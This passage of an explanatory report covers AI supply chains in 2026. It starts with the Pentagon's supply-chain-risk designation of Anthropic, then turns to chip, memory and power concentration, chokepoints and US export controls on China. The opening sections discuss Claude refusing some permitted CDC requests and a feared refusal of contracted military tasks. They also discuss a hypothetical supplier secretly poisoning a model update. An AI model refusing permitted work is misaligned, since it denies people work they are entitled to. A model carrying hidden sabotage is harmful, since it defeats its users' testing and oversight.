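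The California court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the department's original case. A four-page memorandum said that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that Anthropic's terms would give it a veto over operations. It also said that the risk had grown because Anthropic had become hostile in the press. In court, the department dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

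Anthropic replied that it cannot see, change or shut down a model after the department installs it. The department and its contractors also test every new version before using it. Judge Rita Lin accepted this evidence, which the government had not rebutted. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and found no reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its product. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had not properly considered less drastic measures.

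The appeals court read the second law more broadly. The majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which does not require malice, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and allowed by its contract. They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions and "no quarrel" with the California ruling. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal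 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two rulings can both stand because they apply laws with different wording. The appeals court's decision lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it, but does not ban Claude from the whole federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but it had not decided by 20 November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal the California ruling.

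### Whether the label fits a dispute over terms

The department has a good practical reason to avoid a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential product. A commander who depends on Claude needs to know whether it will do the task. But the department can read a contract before signing it, and Judge Lin noted that it was free to choose another supplier. It does not need a procedure for finding hidden faults to learn of a restriction the supplier has openly insisted on.

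A refusal that Anthropic has trained into Claude is closer to an ordinary supply chain problem, because it is part of the product and could surprise the user. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The department can test the model on the tasks it needs to find such refusals, although testing may miss unusual ones.

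A supplier that secretly poisoned an update would clearly fit the label, and neither a signature nor a bill of materials would reveal the tampering. However, any AI supplier could do this. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the appeals court's hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That opacity is a reason to test all models carefully, but it does not distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. To single out one company, the department would need evidence that the company was more likely than others to hide something.

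The government's account of the section 3252 designation also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers said the designation would still allow a contractor, under a general licence, to use Claude to write software for a national security system. A saboteur could do serious damage through that code, and the finished software's bill of materials might not list Claude.

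The appeals court may be right about the words of section 4713, but its reading makes "supply chain risk" less useful as a security term. A security officer who sees the label cannot tell whether to search for hidden code or read the contract. A buyer can avoid this confusion by recording the risk of hidden code separately from the contract's restrictions. The Australian guidance already recommends choosing models whose documentation lists their known limitations. That list could include the uses the supplier forbids and the tasks the model refused in testing.

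## Securing chips, data centres and electricity

Components for AI infrastructure must be delivered as well as sound. Buyers of ordinary computers can usually ignore the risk that a component never arrives, but builders of frontier AI cannot, because they depend on few suppliers and only one company makes one of the essential machines.

### From a lithography machine to a working chip

A frontier AI chip combines a processor with very fast memory. Making one and putting it to work takes five main steps:

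1. A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto a wafer of silicon. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.
2. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, uses these machines to produce the processor. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced wafers.
3. A memory company stacks memory chips on top of one another. The result, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy.
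4. A packaging plant joins the processor and the memory on a thin silicon base with very dense wiring. TSMC also does about 90% of this work.
5. Contractors build the chips into servers and send them to a data centre. NVIDIA's annual report names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared such stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, with which competition authorities measure how far a few suppliers dominate a market. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the suppliers' market shares, then:

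index = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + …)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A single supplier gives the maximum of 10,000, and US agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at 50%, 33% and 18% in the second quarter of 2026. These shares give an index of about 3,900, the same as a market with 2.6 equal-sized suppliers (10,000 divided by 3,900).

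| Stage | Largest suppliers | Share | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | 1 |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | About 90% | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% | 2.6 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 90% | 1.2 |
| AI chip design | NVIDIA | About 86% | 1.4 |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% together | 7.1 |

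TSMC's market share depends on which chips the market includes. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts it at 72.5% of total foundry revenue, but that total includes simpler chips that cannot replace an AI processor.

Having few suppliers does not in itself cause a shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the shortage eased. Memory then became the main constraint, although it has three suppliers. All three have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

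Processors were easier to get than advanced packaging or HBM because AI companies could take capacity from other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Most of the other wafers went into products such as phones and personal computers. An AI company can outbid a phone maker for a wafer, but for HBM it mostly has to outbid other AI companies. As AI takes a larger share of advanced wafers, there will be less capacity left to take from other buyers.

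### Where the largest AI sites are

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares sites by how much electricity their computers can draw, excluding cooling. The three largest in November 2026 were all in the United States. The table also includes a Chinese site from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), though that site is not the fourth-largest in the world.

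| Site | Country | Owner or main user | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | United States | Amazon and Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | United States | SpaceX | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | OpenAI | 824 MW |
| Horinger | China | Huawei | 170 MW |

The five largest sites under construction are also American. The biggest, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. These are Epoch AI's estimates, and it expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its data leaves out some sites, particularly small ones.

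Company proposals suggest the pattern will continue. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that North America had 80% of the power capacity in the giant projects companies proposed in 2025, though they will not build all of them. Data centres overall are somewhat more spread out. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reports that the United States, Europe and China together account for about 85% of data centre electricity use.

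A developer can spread its computing among data centres with different owners. Anthropic uses Amazon's New Carlisle data centre and, according to Epoch AI (2026), arranged to use Colossus 2 from June 2026, so a business dispute with Amazon would not cut it off from both. A new American law might affect both sites, and a developer would struggle to find one of similar size abroad.

### Grid queues and building times

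The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the electricity use of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, up 17% from about 415 TWh in 2024. If the computers at Colossus 2 ran at full load all year, they would use:

946 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.3 TWh

That one site's use would equal 1.7% of the 2025 total. The true figure may be lower because computers do not always run at full load, or higher because the calculation leaves out cooling. With Epoch AI's usual 40% allowance for cooling and other equipment at peak load, the site could use up to 11.6 TWh.

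The world has enough electricity for data centres. The IEA expects them to use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, and no company controls the supply of electricity the way ASML controls the supply of EUV machines. The difficulty is delivering a thousand megawatts to one site. A grid operator has to check whether its lines can carry the extra power, and may need to build new ones before it can connect a large data centre or the power station that will supply it.

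Chips can be ready long before the transmission lines needed to power them. Epoch AI estimates that the Colossus 1 data centre doubled its computing capacity between September 2024 and February 2025. Akimitsu reports that a typical new American power station waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two years in 2008. A new transmission line can take four to eight years.

The length of a grid connection queue can exaggerate the shortage. About 2,600 gigawatts of generating capacity were waiting to connect in the United States, more than five times the country's average output in 2025. Even allowing for solar and wind farms running below full capacity, nobody expects to need all of these projects. Data centre companies also announce projects they may never build, and often ask for larger connections than they initially need, so grid operators must guess which applicants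 are serious.

Some American developers plan to avoid waiting for a grid connection by burning natural gas on site. The IEA calculates that they would need generators with 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand, so a 1,000 MW site would need 1,300 to 1,700 MW. This is partly because an AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. Gas turbines are also scarce, with orders up 70% in 2025, so developers may have to wait for turbines instead. About a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building.

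A cheaper option is a flexible connection, under which a data centre gets power sooner if it agrees to use less when supply is short. AI training suits this arrangement better than many other kinds of computing, because pausing a training run for an hour is easier than stopping a service that customers are using.

### Second suppliers, stocks, spare capacity and substitutes

The usual protections against a missing part each help at some stages of AI infrastructure and do little at others.

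Another supplier has to be able to make the same part in time. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung both brought chips made with "2-nanometre" processes, the newest generation, to market before TSMC did, so TSMC is not the only company that can make very advanced processors. But those chips were for computers and phones, and a design made for TSMC's process needs substantial changes before Samsung can manufacture it. A company that wants to be able to switch has to pay for a second version of its design before supply is disrupted. EUV machines have only one maker, and paying in advance would not produce a second one soon.

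Stockpiling works best for materials that are cheap to buy and store. Gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, accounts for very little of a chip's cost, and China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply. If a metal makes up 0.1% of the cost of making a chip, a tenfold rise in its price adds only 0.9% to that cost, but manufacturers can't make the chip without the metal. Akimitsu concludes that the danger in such markets is losing the supply, not paying a higher price. A factory could keep several years' supply of such a metal at little cost.

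The four largest designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, so storing three months' supply of these more expensive parts would have cost about $13 billion, and the stock would have lost value as newer chips appeared. Large purchases for storage can also cause the shortage that buyers fear. TrendForce reports that manufacturers of televisions and computers bought chips early in 2026, which left some foundries with less capacity for simpler chips.

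A chip shortage mainly threatens the growth of AI services, while a power failure could interrupt those people already use. If TSMC's factories closed tomorrow, existing models would keep running on the large stock of chips that AI companies have already installed. Deliveries would also continue for a while, because TSMC makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. A power cut stops a data centre as soon as its batteries and generators run out.

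Spare capacity is scarce at every stage of chip production. TSMC's most heavily used advanced processes were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. ASML's *Strategic report* lists orders worth €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, more than 14 months of sales at that year's rate. An idle duplicate of a one-gigawatt data centre would cost about $38 billion, by the estimate used earlier. But a developer that uses half of its chips for training could lose half of its sites and still serve its customers by pausing that training. Few other industries can divert so much capacity from developing future products to serving present customers.

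Huawei's Ascend chips can substitute for the best chips, but they need more electricity to do the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that the Horinger data centre, which runs on Ascend chips, has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Horinger's computers can draw about 18% as much power as Colossus 2's, so Colossus 2 gets roughly two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. This matters less to an operator with plenty of electricity, which can make up for weaker chips by using more of them if it can get enough chips.

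### When several suppliers fail together

Suppose two suppliers each fail to deliver in 5% of years. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same year with probability:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

If two suppliers each fail in 5% of years, and their failures are independent, a buyer would expect to lose both about once in 400 years. But if both fail only when a firm they both depend on fails, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the buyer loses both about once in 20 years and the second supplier adds no protection.

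Most pairs of suppliers share some risks but not others. Let c be the probability that a shared problem stops both, and q the probability that each one fails for its own reasons in a year without a shared problem. Then:

one particular supplier fails: c + (1 − c) × q

both fail: c + (1 − c) × q²

If the yearly chance of a shared failure (c) is 1% and the chance of each supplier failing separately (q) is about 4%, each supplier still fails in 5% of years. Both fail in about 1.2% of years, nearly five times the figure for independent suppliers, although only a fifth of each one's failures have a shared cause. Adding a third supplier with the same weakness would lower the chance of losing all of them only to 1.0%, so the buyer would do better to spend the money on reducing the shared risk.

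AI companies can easily overlook such risks. A cloud company might buy chips from both NVIDIA and AMD to have two suppliers, but TSMC makes the processors for both and packages them with their memory. SK Hynix and Samsung together supply 83% of HBM, and both are South Korean, so a war or blockade there could affect both. Memory and processor makers also buy EUV machines from ASML, whose output depends on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, as heise online's *Lithography systems* reports.

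Disruptions at these suppliers would take effect at different speeds. If ASML stopped delivering, the memory factories could keep using their existing machines for as long as spare parts lasted, but they could not expand as planned. A failure at TSMC would stop the production of new processors at once. A buyer should therefore ask each supplier which parts it could not replace, who makes them, and how long it could work without them. If two suppliers name the same company, having contracts with both protects the buyer less than it appears to.

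### The disruptions of 2026

In 2026, AI companies and their suppliers had to deal with a memory shortage, armed conflict and local opposition to data centres. The memory shortage began because the four largest designers wanted more HBM than the three makers could produce, so each maker reached its limit at about the same time. The probabilities above describe suppliers that fail, for example because of a fire or bankruptcy, so they don't account for this kind of shortage. Buyers can protect themselves better by reserving future output or helping to pay for a factory, but a small company cannot afford to do what NVIDIA can.

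The shortage also spread beyond AI. Counterpoint Research reports that the market for DRAM, the ordinary memory from which companies make HBM, grew almost fivefold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. CXMT, a Chinese company, increased its share from 4% to 10%. New suppliers can therefore grow when prices are high, though a maker of ordinary memory cannot necessarily make HBM.

The IEA reports that attackers have targeted data centres in conflict zones, and that a conflict in the Middle East has caused an energy crisis. An operator can protect its models from an attack on a building by keeping copies of the weights elsewhere, but to keep running them it also needs computing capacity at another site, preferably one on a different electricity grid and in a different country.

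Communities have also opposed new data centres, often over electricity prices and the environment. A local moratorium, or temporary ban on building, can delay a project even when the company has the chips and money. It does not affect existing sites, and the company may be able to build elsewhere. The IEA argues that new data centres can raise electricity prices where supplies are tight, but need not where the grid has power to spare. A company is therefore more likely to win consent if it chooses its site carefully and pays for the grid improvements it needs.

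### Why governments value chokepoints

A chokepoint makes buyers vulnerable but can give power to a government that controls it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. Akimitsu summarises their argument that a state with authority over the central points of an economic network can deny an adversary access to them (the chokepoint effect) or gather information from what passes through them (the panopticon effect).

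China has used the chokepoint effect with gallium. It required export licences for the metal in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. However, this power may weaken if China uses it often. Gallium is a by-product of refining common aluminium ores, so China's dominance comes from its refineries rather than its geology. Other countries could build refineries, although they would need time and probably subsidies.

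The United States controls advanced chips less directly. American companies design most of them, but a Dutch company makes the EUV machines and a Taiwanese one makes the processors, so Washington needs other governments to cooperate. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that no country is fully independent, since American designers rely on Asian factories, which rely on foreign equipment. A government that cuts off another country may therefore lose something it needs.

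People who want international limits on AI have a different reason to value chokepoints. Inspectors could not keep track of AI chips if thousands of factories in a hundred countries made them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring the fewer than 20 factories that can make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking each chip from the factory to an approved data centre and normally refusing transfers outside the agreement.

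Making the supply chain more resilient makes it somewhat harder to oversee, because inspectors have more to watch when a government pays for more factories in more places. Going from one chip-packaging company to three could greatly reduce the risk of losing them all, if the three had few risks in common. Inspectors who already visit 20 factories could probably manage the extra sites. Governments could have both resilience and oversight if new suppliers opened in countries that allowed inspections.

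The conflict is much harder to resolve when the new suppliers belong to a rival that would refuse to cooperate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. It also warns that a country might join an agreement, build chip factories and then withdraw, keeping factories that would produce chips for many years.

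### US chip controls on China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and later extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed part of this policy. Officials now review licence applications for certain chips case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them. The change covers NVIDIA's H200, a powerful chip from an older generation, but exports of the newer Blackwell chips are still barred.

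The Federal Register text sets several conditions for exporters. An exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States. Production for China must not take foundry capacity away from American customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen remote users of the chips. The foundry condition is unusual because it both protects American supplies and limits China's.

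On 16 November 2026, the government tightened the controls in another way. Chinese companies had been renting chips in foreign data centres, mainly in South-East Asia, which the existing export rules did not prevent. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains the main changes:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that rents large amounts of computing to Chinese companies or those of other restricted countries.
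- If a data centre will not give enough information about its customers, the rule treats the exporter as knowing that it needs a licence.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for some American companies.
- Data centres that already rent large amounts to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence.

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts the rule's threshold for "large amounts" at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That is less than 1% of Horinger's capacity, so the rule covers far more than giant data centres. The rule is also an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, because American officials can learn who rents the chips even when they allow the rental.

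The best evidence that the export controls work is the difference in computing capacity. NVIDIA cannot legally sell its best chips in China, and Horinger has a small fraction of Colossus 2's capacity. New restrictions also closed most of the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion worth to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before that happened. Those shipments gave Chinese companies a stock to use afterwards, so announcing a restriction in advance can weaken it.

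The gap between two sites does not measure the gap between two countries, and the controls do not fully block Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a think tank's projection that rented foreign chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If so, renting would add a third to the capacity inside China in 2026 and half in 2027. A former OpenAI researcher has also alleged in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies built their latest models with Blackwell chips.

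Smuggling is another problem, because finished chips pass through many buyers and are harder to watch than the few large factories that make them. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting NVIDIA's chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 but had still not placed export restrictions on the company.

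The quality of Chinese models is weaker evidence against export controls on chips than it seems. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed models in 2026. But the Chinese developers may have used rented or smuggled chips, or trained on the outputs of American models, and nobody knows how good their models would be without the controls. More computing power would also let Chinese companies serve more customers, which tests of a model's quality do not measure.

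The most serious objection to the export controls is that they encourage China to build its own supply chain. *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Chinese companies have worked harder on their own chips since 2022, and that American officials hoped H200 sales would slow this work. The Chinese government wanted to become less dependent on foreign chips anyway, so the controls probably sped up the effort without causing it.

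Selling chips to China has a major drawback if the aim is to limit its computing. Epoch AI cites a report that sales under the January rule could reach one million H200s. That would be about 12 times Horinger's current capacity, and far more than the 750-chip limit on rentals is likely to keep from Chinese companies. If exporters sell nearly that many, the controls will mostly affect which American chips Chinese companies use and do much less to limit their total computing.
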